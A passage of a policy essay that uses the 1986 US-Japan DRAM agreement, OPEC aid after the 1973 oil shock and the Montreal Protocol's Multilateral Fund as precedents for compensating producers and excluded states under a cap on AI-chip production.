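Japanese firms raised their share of the world DRAM market from under 30% in 1978 to 75% in 1986, while the American share fell from 70% to 20% (Irwin 1996, *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, National Bureau of Economic Research). When demand slumped in 1985, most American producers left the DRAM market. Micron, then a very small company in Idaho, stayed and accused four Japanese firms of dumping. The US Commerce Department then opened its own case on newer DRAMs.

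Dumping usually means selling abroad for less than at home. But Flamm (1993), in *Forward Pricing versus Fair Value*, points out that Micron acknowledged American prices might be slightly higher than Japanese ones. Micron complained instead that prices did not cover the full average cost of production, to which American law added an 8% profit. Flamm argues that a chipmaker can have ordinary commercial reasons to sell below that level. In a slump, an existing factory is worth running as long as the price covers materials and labour. Production costs also fall as engineers gain experience, so early sales at a loss can pay off later.

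The law took no account of this. The Commerce Department calculated dumping margins averaging about 40% on the newer DRAMs, which would have become import duties of that size. The two governments settled shortly before midnight on 30 July 1986, just ahead of the deadline, on these terms:

- Every quarter, the Commerce Department would give each Japanese company a minimum price for its American sales, called a fair market value and based on the company's own costs.
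- Japan would monitor the prices of its chip exports to other countries, so that firms did not simply dump there instead.
- A secret letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had no legal power over how much firms produced, so it published forecasts of supply and demand that served as production targets. A firm that ignored them risked delays to its export licences. At first many firms got around the rules. Irwin repeats stories of traders who bought cheap chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and drove them into the United States. A car boot held about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 a chip was worth well over $40,000 a trip.

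In February 1987 MITI told firms to cut output by 10%. The American chip industry's association accused it of creating "artificial shortages", although it is hard to see how else MITI could have raised prices around the world. In April President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. His administration said the tariffs on $135 million of these goods were for continued dumping in other countries, and those on the other $165 million were for slow progress on market share. It lifted the dumping tariffs by November, once it judged that the dumping had stopped, and kept the rest until 1991. Some MITI officials were reportedly pleased with the tariffs, which gave Japanese firms a reason to obey the ministry.

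### Output and prices from 1986 to 1989

The price of a 256-kilobit (256K) DRAM chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, when it would normally have fallen sharply. Memory prices had been falling for 20 years, and *Measurement of DRAM Prices* (Flamm 1993) calls this the first substantial and sustained rise on record. Between early 1987 and early 1988, American contract prices for the 256K chip rose by 60%, while buyers without contracts saw retail prices for immediate delivery quadruple.

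The 10% cut does not show up as a fall in Japanese firms' total chip production. Parsons (1999), in *Stylized Facts of Firm-Level Investment Behavior in the Semiconductor Industry*, gives yearly figures for each company. Adding up NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and Fujitsu gives these totals:

| Year | Chip production (¥ billion) | Investment in chip plants and equipment (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1,825 | 549 |
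| 1985 | 1,430 | 334 |
| 1986 | 1,456 | 160 |
| 1987 | 1,637 | 190 |
| 1988 | 2,082 | 315 |
| 1989 | 2,293 | 383 |

The value of production rose by more than half between 1986 and 1989, but that figure includes the effect of higher prices and covers all chips, of which memory was only about 30%. Investment, a more informative measure, had already collapsed in the slump, barely recovered in 1987, and was still 30% below its 1984 level in 1989. When computer makers wanted more memory again, the industry had too few factories to supply it.

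### The agreement or demand?

Economists disagree about how much of the price rise the agreement caused. Kenneth Flamm attributes a good deal of it to the agreement. According to *Flawed Policy*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, his book *Mismanaged Trade?* (1996) argues that American policy unintentionally created a Japanese cartel, which MITI guided at first and the firms later ran themselves. Irwin thinks prices jumped mainly because demand for computers surged, and that MITI's production cuts made the jump worse. He also sees signs of collusion, so the two differ mostly in emphasis.

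Two comparisons support Flamm. DRAM prices inside Japan, where the floor did not apply, fell below Japanese export prices. A worldwide rise in demand would not explain that gap. The agreement also set minimum prices for EPROMs, another type of memory chip, but EPROM prices did not jump. Japanese firms had less power to raise them because their share of that market was much smaller and American firms had never left it.

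The evidence on investment is less clear. Baldwin (1990), in *The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, argues that the price floor forced firms to reduce capacity. Parsons finds that Toshiba, the largest DRAM maker, held back, but that NEC and Fujitsu increased investment faster than production in the later years of the agreement. A guaranteed minimum price can even encourage a firm to build a new factory by making it less risky.

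The agreement probably raised export prices, and demand probably explains much of the size and timing of the jump. Nobody appears to have separated the two effects convincingly, which suggests that a baseline price for AI chips would be hard to agree on.

### Who gained and who paid

Japanese producers made about $1.2 billion in profit from one-megabit DRAMs alone in 1988, according to market analysts cited by Irwin. That was their total profit on the chip, and they would have earned some of it without the agreement. Irwin also cites a rough estimate by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that the agreement cost buyers $1.2 billion, while foreign producers gained $835 million and American producers gained $260 million.

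On those figures, about 70 cents of every dollar that buyers lost went to foreign producers, mostly Japanese, and only about 9 cents was a loss that no one gained. Flamm believes that buyers lost much more than Japanese producers gained. The difference would matter to a fund for excluded states, because a tax can recover money that moved from buyers to sellers but not the value of computers that were never built.

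American producers' gains went mainly to two companies. Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988, and DRAM may have provided as much as 60% of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988.

### How the limit paid for its own acceptance

Washington threatened Japan with duties, then offered an agreement that avoided them and let Japanese firms keep the money from higher prices. It did not pay Japan to accept. In an invented example, a 40% duty on a $2.50 DRAM chip would have raised the price to $3.50 and given the extra dollar to the US Treasury. A minimum price of $3.50 would have cost the buyer the same, but the Japanese company would have kept the dollar, so an exporter would prefer the minimum price.

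A supply limit that lets sellers keep the higher price therefore pays them for agreeing to it. Buyers fund that payment, and no one has to vote for it. Oil exporters kept the proceeds of scarcity in much the same way after 1973. With AI chips, governments would not have to argue over the size of the payment, but if producers kept all the scarcity rent, none would be left for excluded states.

Producers wouldn't need all of the scarcity rent to match their profits without a cap, though. The firm in the earlier example makes $150,000 by selling ten AI chips without a cap. To make the same amount from six chips under the cap, it would have to keep $10,000 of the $30,000 scarcity rent on each. The other $20,000 per chip could go elsewhere. Japan's firms kept the whole gain because no one tried to tax it.

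Firms may also accept a limit and then break it. Japanese chipmakers gained as a group from high prices, but each could gain more by selling extra chips while its rivals held back. That is why MITI had so much trouble in the first year, despite offering firms a more profitable market. The temptation would be much greater with AI chips. At the hypothetical capped price of $60,000, a firm would make $45,000 on every chip it sold above its quota, so enforcing the limit would still require a lot of inspection.

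The arrangement also did not help the chipmakers' equipment suppliers. American suppliers had publicly opposed the chip industry's original complaint about access to the Japanese market because they expected any settlement to reduce Japanese investment. One of their officials said in 1985 that Japanese orders were keeping American suppliers in business. Under a fabrication cap, letting SK hynix keep its profits would not help ASML or the Dutch government.

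### Buyers without compensation

The agreement did not compensate buyers in any country. Computer makers suffered most, and those outside Japan also had to compete with Japanese rivals that could buy memory more cheaply at home. In *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, Baldwin (1994) concludes that the price floor harmed American industrial interests more than Japanese ones.

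American buyers eventually organised, and in 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a lobby group for computer companies. The two governments dropped the minimum prices, which had applied for nearly five years, when they renewed the agreement in 1991.

The European Community instead filed a complaint in October 1986 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the world trade rules that the World Trade Organization later took over. It argued that the agreement raised prices for European buyers and gave American firms privileged access to Japan. After two rounds of consultations failed, GATT members agreed in April 1987 to set up a panel. In March 1988 the panel found that Japan's commitment to keep export prices high broke the rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan, U.S. Consider Revising Microchip Pact*.

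The GATT panel found that Japan committed a violation by monitoring the prices of exports to third countries, which the panel treated as a government restriction on exports. It did not find that the market-share promise discriminated against Europe. GATT's council adopted the report on 4 May, but Raghavan (1988) observed in *Semi-Conductor Panel Report Adopted, But* that this left open the larger question of whether two governments could organise a world market between them.

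Japan then said it would stop monitoring those sales, but European buyers got no refund. Their relief ended in 1989, when the European Community made its own agreement with Japan that set minimum prices for Japanese chips sold in Europe. The Community had objected to the high prices arranged by the United States, but it also wanted to protect its own chipmakers.

Excluded states could try a similar case against a fabrication cap. A limit on production alone might survive, but quotas on each country's chip imports would be easier to attack, unless the members won on the national security exception. Winning the case could take a year or two and might bring no money. A country without the backing of a company like IBM or a bloc like the European Community would also find it harder to turn a ruling into a better deal.

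### The opening for Samsung

High prices also helped firms outside the agreement. The South Korean companies Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai were entering the DRAM market, and Irwin finds that the higher world price sped their entry. They could charge nearly as much as the Japanese firms without following MITI's production targets. By the mid-1990s Samsung had overtaken Toshiba as the world's largest DRAM maker. Hyundai's memory business later became SK hynix, so Samsung and SK hynix, which now lead in high-bandwidth memory, both benefited from the limit on Japanese supply.

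High prices were not enough to bring American producers back. Several companies, including Intel and Hewlett-Packard, backed a joint venture called U.S. Memories in 1989, but it collapsed in January 1990 because too few buyers would invest or commit to future purchases.

After Micron filed a dumping complaint against South Korean firms in 1992, the South Korean government and industry offered Washington an agreement modelled on Japan's, in which the firms would monitor their own export prices. Micron preferred duties and opposed the offer. The Commerce Department then cut Samsung's dumping margin from a preliminary 87% to less than 1%.

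A long fabrication cap could create rivals in the same way, and the cap would then depend on their consent too. If China stayed outside the cap, the most likely rivals would be Chinese memory makers, since Huawei's shortage of foreign memory already gives them a customer. But they would find it harder to catch up than Samsung did, because ASML could refuse to sell them its EUV machines.

### How far the comparison goes

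Today's memory market is similarly concentrated. Japanese firms made 80–90% of the world's DRAM sales by the late 1980s. Three firms dominate memory today, and data centres were expected to use about 70% of all memory chips in 2026, according to AEI's *Financial markets are sounding the alarm on memory chips*. Buyers also can't easily do without chips. Chips of all kinds made up 15% of the value of American computer output in 1986, and CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* estimates that DRAM alone now accounts for up to 30% of input costs in devices such as phones and laptops. MITI's experience also suggests that a government can guide a few large firms without much formal power, though American tariffs helped MITI do so.

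AI chips are less interchangeable than memory chips. A computer maker could replace a Toshiba DRAM with a Samsung one after some testing, so a newcomer only had to make the same thing at a competitive price. AI chips differ in design and in the software that runs on them, so customers are slower to switch. This would make it harder for new producers to undermine a cap for a while, but it would also let an established designer such as Nvidia claim more of the scarcity rent.

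The larger difference from a fabrication cap is that neither Washington nor Tokyo was trying to keep anyone from getting memory. A Japanese firm could sell the United States as many DRAMs as it liked if it charged enough, and each one-megabit chip held four times as much memory as the 256K chip it replaced. Under such a cap, that growth would be a failure even if prices stayed high. The 1986 agreement is therefore better evidence of how producers respond to scarcity profits than of whether governments could limit the world's supply of computing power.

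## Oil after 1973, when producers kept the rents and gave aid to poor importers

Like Japan's chipmakers after 1986, oil exporters kept the money when prices soared in 1973–74, but they gave some of it to poorer countries, although no treaty required them to. Their record is a fair test of how well producer states might look after excluded states if a fabrication cap left this up to them.

### What the price rise cost

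Imported crude oil cost an average of about $2 a barrel in mid-1973 and over $10 by the end of 1974, according to the CIA's *Contribution to Chapter of CIEP Annual Report*. Arab exporters had cut production during the October 1973 war with Israel. Members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) were also taking control of their oil from Western companies, which let them set the price. OPEC had no production quotas yet, and economists still argue about how much of the price rise came from deliberate limits on supply. Only part of the extra income was therefore scarcity rent in the strict sense.

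In January 1974 the World Bank estimated that 11 oil exporters would earn $65 billion more that year than in 1973, with $55 billion coming from rich countries and $10 billion from poorer ones. Jolly's *Assessing the Economic Impact on Developing Countries and Its Implications for Policy* reports these figures and counts 21 hardest-hit countries with 779 million people, most of them in India. The exporters had about 250 million people. According to a statement at a U.S. Senate hearing, the extra $10 billion was more than developing countries received in official aid.

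The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency, estimated in its 1975 annual report that the main oil exporters' combined surplus with the rest of the world grew from $6 billion to $70 billion in a year. The deficit of developing countries without oil grew from $9 billion to about $28 billion, partly because food and fertiliser also became more expensive.

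### How much came back as aid

In July 1981, a British minister gave Parliament yearly figures for OPEC aid and for developing countries' oil imports (Hansard, *HC Deb 31 July 1981 vol 9 cc571-2W*). Subtracting the 1973 import bill from each later year's bill shows roughly how much more these countries spent on oil.

| Year | Developing countries' oil imports ($ billion) | Increase over 1973 ($ billion) | OPEC aid ($ billion) | Aid as a share of the increase |
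|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 9.1 | – | 1.3 | – |
| 1974 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 3.4 | 23% |
| 1975 | 27.7 | 18.6 | 5.5 | 30% |
| 1976 | 32.3 | 23.2 | 5.6 | 24% |
| 1977 | 35.4 | 26.2 | 5.8 | 22% |
| 1978 | 36.5 | 27.4 | 4.3 | 16% |

Over the five years after 1973, aid from the exporters came to about 22% of the increase in poor importers' oil bills. The true share could be higher, because the import figures include growth in the amount of oil bought. The CIA's *The Less Developed Countries Face the Oil Price Problem* assumed no such growth and forecast an increase of $8.5 billion for 1974. That year's aid would have covered about 40% of it. But the exporters were already giving $1.3 billion before the price rise. Excluding that amount, the share for 1974 falls to 14% on the parliamentary figures and 25% on the CIA's. Some of the aid was in loans.

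The exporters could have afforded much more. Their 1974 aid was about 5% of the $65 billion in extra revenue, and refunding the poorer importers in full would have taken about 15%. If a fabrication cap allowed a million chips a year and each earned the hypothetical $30,000 of scarcity rent, 5% of that rent would be $1.5 billion, half of what the UN secretary-general requested for his global AI fund.

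Selling oil to poor countries at a lower price would have helped them directly, but Jolly notes that OPEC seemed to have ruled this out.

### Who was paid

According to a December 1974 memo in the World Bank's *VPD* (1974), a file of correspondence with the bank's president, the oil exporters had pledged $7.6 billion directly to other governments on easy terms and would probably pay out about $2.5 billion that year. Most of both sums was for Egypt and Syria, which had fought Israel in 1973. Neither was on the UN's list of countries hurt most by the crisis. If the two took half of all OPEC aid in 1974, everyone else recovered about 11% of the added oil bill.

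The memo also lists pledges by recipient for 32 countries on the UN's list. The pledges totaled $2.6 billion, 70% of it for India and Pakistan. Seventeen of the countries received no pledges.

To see whether countries with larger losses were promised more aid, one can compare the aid pledged to each country with the most it could borrow from a special IMF oil fund in 1974. The IMF based that limit mainly on the extra cost of the country's oil imports, so it is a rough measure of its loss.

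| Country | OPEC members' pledges ($ million) | IMF borrowing limit ($ million) | Pledge per dollar of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia | 114 | 2 | $63 |
| Mauritania | 169 | 8 | $21 |
| Pakistan | 799 | 150 | $5.30 |
| Bangladesh | 137 | 62 | $2.20 |
| India | 1,051 | 773 | $1.40 |
| Ethiopia | 1 | 20 | 5 cents |
| Ghana | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 43 | 0 |
| Tanzania | 0 | 38 | 0 |

Somalia and Mauritania had just joined the Arab League. Kenya, Tanzania and Ghana had recently broken off relations with Israel, as Arab governments wanted, but they got no direct pledge in return. They may have had little left to bargain with after the break. Excluded states that endorse a chip cap before discussing compensation could be in the same position.

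Religion explains who received aid less well than politics does. Pakistan did well, but India, which is mostly Hindu, received the largest pledge on the list, and Niger and Chad, with large Muslim populations, had none. The figures are also incomplete. The World Bank found donors and recipients reluctant to report their dealings, and it could trace only $867 million of the $1,577 million that Iran told the UN it had committed. Some African countries also got help through a separate Arab fund.

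The Christian Science Monitor's *Study says OPEC funnels more aid to Mideast* reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that Arab donors gave aid almost exclusively according to their own regional concerns. They had pledged $1.46 billion to Africa at a 1977 summit, but the OECD could identify only $62 million of it in the two African development institutions it checked.

Chip producers would have similar temptations. Taiwan would have a reason to favour the dozen or so countries that recognise it. The United States might favour members of Pax Silica.

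### The OPEC Fund and the formula its members rejected

In October 1975 Venezuela proposed a scheme that would have tied aid to loss. *The Alternative Proposals*, a passage from a 1983 book on the OPEC Fund, explains how it would have worked:

1. Each exporter would pay a fixed fraction of the oil price on every barrel it exported.
2. The money would go into a common account, initially for two years.
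3. Developing countries that bought most of their oil from OPEC would receive grants in proportion to their net oil imports.

Iran was willing to pay 10 cents a barrel for three years. That was about 1% of the price, the same rate as the AI levy that French advisers suggested before the Paris summit.

*The Alternative Proposals* gives several reasons why other members disliked the plan. The large exporters were not always the members best able to pay. Most of the grants would have gone to fairly well-off, industrializing developing countries that used a lot of oil. And linking payments to oil imports would have looked like an admission that OPEC was responsible for the importers' troubles, which its members had always denied.

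The second objection would be stronger for chips than for oil. A fund that paid excluded states in proportion to their chip purchases would give Brazil some money and Niger almost none. A chip fund would need to base payments on something else, such as population or income.

The 13 members instead created the OPEC Special Fund, now called the OPEC Fund, in January 1976. It began with $800 million, and they added $800 million the next year. *The History of the OPEC Fund* (Reiserer, 2026) describes it as strictly neutral in politics. Reiserer writes for the fund, but its lending was certainly spread more widely than the direct pledges. Its first six borrowers included Samoa, Sri Lanka and the Central African Republic, and by July 1983 it had approved loans to 82 countries.

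The loans totaled just over $1.8 billion in about seven years, and the yearly average was roughly 1% of the increase in developing countries' oil bill in 1978. OPEC's members accepted neutral rules for a small part of their aid and kept control of the rest.

### Loans from the IMF

Exporters also lent money to the IMF, which lent it on to importers through a temporary "oil facility" in 1974–76. The IMF borrowed 6.9 billion special drawing rights (its unit of account), worth about $8.3 billion at the time, from 16 members and Switzerland. Oil exporters supplied most of the money for the first year.

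Only SDR 2.5 billion of this reached developing countries without oil, according to the Commonwealth Secretariat's *The IMF's Role in the Balance of Payments Problems* (1980). The rest went to better-off borrowers. Between 1977 and 1979 these developing countries repaid more to the IMF than they drew from it.

The lenders earned interest of 7% or 7.25%, so their loans were closer to an investment than to aid. For the poorest borrowers, a separate account cut the interest on loans from the 1975 facility from about 7.7% to 2.7%. The IMF expected SDR 160 million in contributions to that account. Saudi Arabia promised the most, SDR 40 million, and the only other OPEC members to contribute were Iran and Venezuela, with SDR 6 million each. Rich oil-importing countries put up most of the rest. According to a later IMF history, the subsidy eventually covered more than two-thirds of the interest owed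 by 25 countries, though they still had to repay the principal.

### Oil on credit from Mexico and Venezuela

Oil prices more than doubled again in 1979–80. ODI, a British development institute, estimated that each $1 increase in the price of a barrel cost developing countries without oil $1.2 billion directly and another $0.8 billion indirectly. OPEC aid rose by $2.7 billion between 1978 and 1980, enough to cover the direct cost of only a little over $2 of the increase per barrel.

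In August 1980 Venezuela and Mexico, which was not in OPEC, signed an agreement in San José, Costa Rica, to guarantee oil to nine Central American and Caribbean countries. NZPA-Reuter's *Cheap oil for poor States* describes the terms as "special rates". The two sellers would supply all the oil the nine countries needed to import, according to *San Jose Accord*, whose subtitle raises the question of whether the agreement was aid or a way to market petroleum.

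When Venezuela and Mexico renewed their oil aid agreement in the mid-1980s, each supplied 65,000 barrels a day. MEES's *Venezuela and Mexico Renew Oil Aid to Central American Countries* reports that the buyers paid 80% of the price at once and the rest over 20 years. At an assumed $25 a barrel, the deferred 20% came to about $240 million in credit a year. The buyers still owed the full price, but the credit grew automatically with the oil price and the amount of oil they needed, unlike almost all other OPEC-era aid.

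The agreement also lasted. In 1994 the sellers were still lending back 20% of the price on 160,000 barrels a day, although Gutierrez (1994) reports in *OIL-VENEZUELA* that Venezuela was about to tighten the conditions. Low oil prices made the credit cheaper to provide, and the sellers kept steady customers.

The same terms would help buyers of AI chips less. An excluded state buying a $60,000 chip would pay $48,000 up front and $12,000 over 20 years. The first payment alone would be $18,000 more than the chip would have cost without a cap, and the buyer would still be repaying the loan long after the chip was obsolete.

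### The exporters' reply, and the fall in aid

Exporters answered critics by pointing to how much aid they gave relative to their size. Aramco World (1979), the magazine of the company that produced Saudi Arabia's oil, cites OECD figures showing that the kingdom gave away 5.8% of its national income in 1976, compared with about 0.25% for the United States. ESCWA (2015), the UN's commission for Western Asia, reports that Arab donors gave a third of all official aid in the 1970s.

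OPEC's members as a whole gave a smaller share of their income than the Saudis did, but their 1.28% in 1979 was still more than twice Britain's 0.52%. A donor can give a large share of its income, however, and still return only a small part of what its poor customers have lost. A chip-producing state could likewise defend its payments by comparing them with its ordinary foreign aid, so an agreement would have to specify in advance whether payments should be judged against aid or against customers' losses.

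The amount of OPEC aid rose and fell with oil revenue. It reached $7 billion in 1980, but MEES's *OPEC Aid Falls 34% in 1985* puts it at $4.49 billion in 1984 and $3 billion in 1985. Ibrahim Shihata, the OPEC Fund's first head, denied that aid followed the oil price, and Kuwait had indeed set up an aid fund in 1961, before the 1973 price rise.

Aid fell much faster than income. Saudi Arabia gave $3.21 billion in 1984, or 3.19% of its national income. The same share in 1985 would have been about $3.05 billion, but it gave only $2.2 billion. Oil still cost more than twice as much as in 1974, so importers were losing aid before oil became much cheaper. Exporters were short of money because they were selling less oil.

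Chip-producing states that paid access compensation from their own budgets might cut it in the same way, for example if a tighter cap left them with fewer chips to sell. A levy on each chip, paid straight into a fund, would keep the money out of their annual budget disputes, but it would also raise less if sales fell.

### Cheating on quotas

OPEC set its first formal production quotas in March 1982, after high prices had reduced demand and brought in new suppliers such as Britain and Norway. Many members sold more than their quotas allowed or offered hidden discounts. Saudi Arabia held the price up by cutting its own output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to under 3 million by mid-1985, so it lost sales while other members cheated. Later that year it stopped defending the price, won back customers with cheaper terms and raised production. By mid-1986 the price had fallen by more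 than half.

Saudi Arabia's remedy for cheating, flooding the market with oil, would not work for a chip cap. OPEC's members limited supply to make money, so a flood could punish cheats and perhaps restore discipline later. A chip cap would limit supply for safety, and if South Korea cheated and Taiwan responded by making more chips, Taiwan would add to the computing power that both had agreed to prevent. Withholding the cheating state's consent payment would be safer.

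Limiting chip production for safety could either strengthen or weaken the case for compensation. Governments that signed the limit could hardly deny causing the shortage, whereas OPEC's members could blame companies, inflation or Western policy for importers' losses. But the signatories could say that protection from dangerous AI already compensated excluded states. A government that doubted the danger would not accept that as compensation.

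## The ozone treaty, which paid developing states and producers that closed plants

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, rich countries pay developing ones according to a rule, rather than choosing whom to help and how much to give, as oil exporters did. They have also paid chemical companies to close their plants. Most of the money for both has come from a single fund, which makes the treaty the closest precedent for a chip fund that pays producer states as well as excluded ones.

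### The limits, and why China and India stayed out

The ozone layer shields people from harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, did the most damage to it. The 1987 treaty required industrialised countries to freeze their production and consumption of CFCs and then halve both by 1998. Later amendments replaced the halving with a ban from 1996. The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not comply by closing its factories and importing CFCs instead.

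Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals per person each year had longer to comply. They eventually agreed to freeze their use in 1999, cut it by 50% in 2005 and ban it in 2010.

The original treaty offered these countries no money to comply. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, describe how this divided China's government. The chemical industry ministry worried about its CFC plants, most of which had just opened, and the planning commission thought China couldn't afford substitutes. The light industry ministry wanted to join because the treaty banned members from buying goods made with CFCs from non-members, which would shut Chinese refrigerators out of export markets. The ministries agreed that China would stay out until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help.

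China and India were able to hold out because their future use mattered so much. At the 0.3 kilograms per person that the treaty allowed, their roughly two billion people would have used 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of world production in the mid-1980s. They argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay to fix it.

In June 1990, the treaty's members agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund, with a budget of $160 million for its first three years. Donors promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Few treaties come so close to setting a price for a country's consent, though the trade ban probably also influenced both governments.

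### What the fund pays for

The Multilateral Fund pays a developing country's "agreed incremental cost". Zhao and Ortolano define incremental cost as the cost of giving up a chemical minus what the country would have spent to get the same service using it. The cost is "agreed" because the country must agree on the figure with the fund's executive committee, which has seven seats for developed countries and seven for developing countries.

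In an invented example, a refrigerator factory needs to replace its worn-out foam equipment:

1. New CFC equipment would cost $600,000, and equipment for a safer chemical costs $1 million. The difference is $400,000.
2. The safer chemical costs $50,000 a year more, but the new equipment saves $20,000 a year in electricity. Over the two years that the fund agrees to cover, that adds $60,000.
3. The incremental cost is therefore $460,000.
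4. If a company from an industrialised country owns a quarter of the factory, the fund pays only three-quarters of this, or $345,000.

The factory gets nothing for the $600,000 it would have spent anyway. The fund also does not pay for CFC equipment installed after July 1995, so nobody can build a plant just to be paid to convert it. A chip fund could use a similar cut-off date to avoid paying South Korea for factories that its companies rushed to finish before the cap began.

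This rule favours countries that already use a lot of the chemicals. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* shows that the Fund has approved $3.7 billion for larger consumers and $350 million for countries that use very little, though most recipients are in the second group.

For AI chips, the rule would have the same fault as grants based on chip purchases. If a Kenyan ministry had planned to rent $1 million of computing and the cap doubled the price, its incremental cost would be $1 million. A ministry in Niger with no such plans would have an incremental cost of zero. Incremental cost measures the price of a substitute, so it captures little of the value of lost opportunities.

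### Thirty-five years of contributions

Governments pay into the Multilateral Fund from their budgets, roughly in proportion to their UN dues. By 2025 they had pledged $5.14 billion, and the fund had paid out $3.90 billion. The hypothetical cap of a million chips a year would raise as much as those pledges in about two months.

Donors renegotiate the Multilateral Fund's budget every three years. In Kigali in November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027–29, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which runs the treaty's meetings. Of this, $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years. The total is 28% lower than the $965 million that the fund lists for 2024–26.

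The treaty's expert panel had asked for much more. In May, TEAP's *Decision XXXVII/6 Replenishment Task Force Report* (2026) put the need at $1.28–1.76 billion, much of it for cutting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases that the treaty has covered since 2016. By the Kigali meeting, the panel had lowered its range to $1.23–1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The donors agreed to little more than half of the low end of that range. They could fairly point out that the fund still had $335 million unspent.

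Zhao and Ortolano found that Chinese officials wanted to phase out the chemicals early, partly because they feared from the beginning that donors would lose interest. In December 1994 the fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects, and some experts thought donors had slowed their payments once developing countries had joined. Still, donors have kept paying for 35 years without a levy on each sale, while OPEC's aid fell by more than half within five years of its peak.

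### Paying plants to close

Helping refrigerator makers switch chemicals resembles access compensation, because the money goes to users who would otherwise bear the cost of the limit. Closing CFC plants required payments closer to consent payments. A plant that makes only CFCs loses its business, so the fund agreed to compensate owners for lost profits and for laying off workers.

| Country and year of agreement | What would close | Payment | Outcome |
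|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1998 | CFC and halon plants | Under $30 million | Production ended in December 2000 |
| China, 1999 | CFC plants | $150 million | Last six plants closed in July 2007 |
| India, 1999 | CFC plants | $82 million | Production ended in August 2008 |
| China, 2013 | HCFC plants | Up to $385 million | Production due to end by 2030 |

(Halons are chemicals for fighting fires. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons, or HCFCs, replaced CFCs in many products and do less damage to the ozone layer.)

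China's early efforts went badly. In 1996 its production of ozone-damaging chemicals was 94% above its own voluntary target. The fund was then paying for projects one at a time. Zhao and Ortolano report that industrial ministries had an incentive to exaggerate their factories' use of the chemicals, because higher use qualified them for more money.

From the late 1990s the fund paid for whole industries instead. Beijing set a national production limit that fell each year and divided it into quotas that companies could sell to each other or back to the government. It also held auctions in which each halon producer that wanted to close a production line named its price per kilogram, and the government accepted the lowest offers until that year's money ran out. A company that asked too much would lose to a lower bidder, so companies had reason to bid close to their real costs.

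An auction like this would help a chip fund find out the consent price, which a producer would otherwise exaggerate, but it needs competing sellers. Dozens of Chinese plants made these chemicals, while TSMC and ASML have almost no rivals for their most advanced products, so they would not have to worry about a lower bid.

The money came in instalments that depended on results. According to the World Bank (2014), which managed the Chinese programme, inspectors verified that factories had dismantled their old equipment. The programme received $440 million in grants between 1997 and 2013 for all the industries it covered, including the $150 million for CFC plants. China closed its last CFC plants two and a half years before the deadline. India's agreement also used falling quotas and outside audits, and its producers finished 17 months early.

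Russia was a more awkward case. The treaty classed it as an industrialised country, so it could not draw on the Multilateral Fund and should have stopped making CFCs by 1996. It missed the deadline and pleaded poverty after the Soviet collapse. The World Bank organised a "special initiative" in which ten governments and the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, paid seven Russian plants to close. (Russia later did much better out of the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that gave it spare emission permits to sell.)

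The payments rewarded Russia for doing late what it had already promised to do. But they cost little, production stopped within about two years, and the plant closures cut off a source of CFCs for smugglers. If a chip treaty barred payments to any member in breach, the other members might have to choose between expelling that member and tolerating the breach.

The HCFC deal with China had stricter conditions. ACHR News' *Agreement will eliminate China's production of HCFCs* (2013) reports that China had to retire idle factory capacity as well as active capacity. Companies also had to dismantle the closed lines and couldn't switch them to making HCFCs as a raw material for other chemicals, a use the treaty does not limit. A fabrication cap could have the same loophole if a factory relabelled its AI chips as gaming graphics chips.

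The first $95 million was for cutting yearly HCFC output by 47,000 tonnes by 2015, or about $2 per kilogram. Output in 2015 was only 85% of the permitted maximum, according to the World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II*.

### The return of CFC-11

In May 2018 American and European scientists reported in *Nature* that atmospheric CFC-11 was falling only about half as fast as in 2002–12. Somebody seemed to be releasing roughly 13,000 extra tonnes a year, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) explains how investigators traced the gas to eastern China.

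The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, bought samples from Chinese suppliers online and found CFC-11 in mixtures for making insulating foam. It suspected that regulation had caused the problem. China had tightened its building standards in 2012 and begun phasing out HCFC-141b, the foam makers' usual chemical, in 2013. The price of HCFC-141b rose, which made the banned CFC-11 profitable again, and some companies secretly went back to using it.

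At a treaty meeting that July, the Chinese delegation called the EIA's accusations baseless. Samoa's delegate warned that if large producers cheated, "all of the efforts of the small island developing states will be wasted." Japan said it might be difficult to keep supporting the fund at the same level if developing countries were still producing CFC-11.

China then inspected 1,172 companies in three months. Ten had products containing CFC-11, and two illegal production sites accounted for 29.9 tonnes. China ran another nationwide campaign in 2019, and atmospheric measurements showed emissions falling sharply. By then, scientists had traced more than half of the unexpected emissions to China. China received no formal penalty, and later raised its fines for illegal production.

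The EIA had estimated Chinese emissions at more than 10,000 tonnes a year, so the 29.9 tonnes were less than 0.3% of that. Inspectors probably never found most of the production, although the threat of inspection seems to have stopped it.

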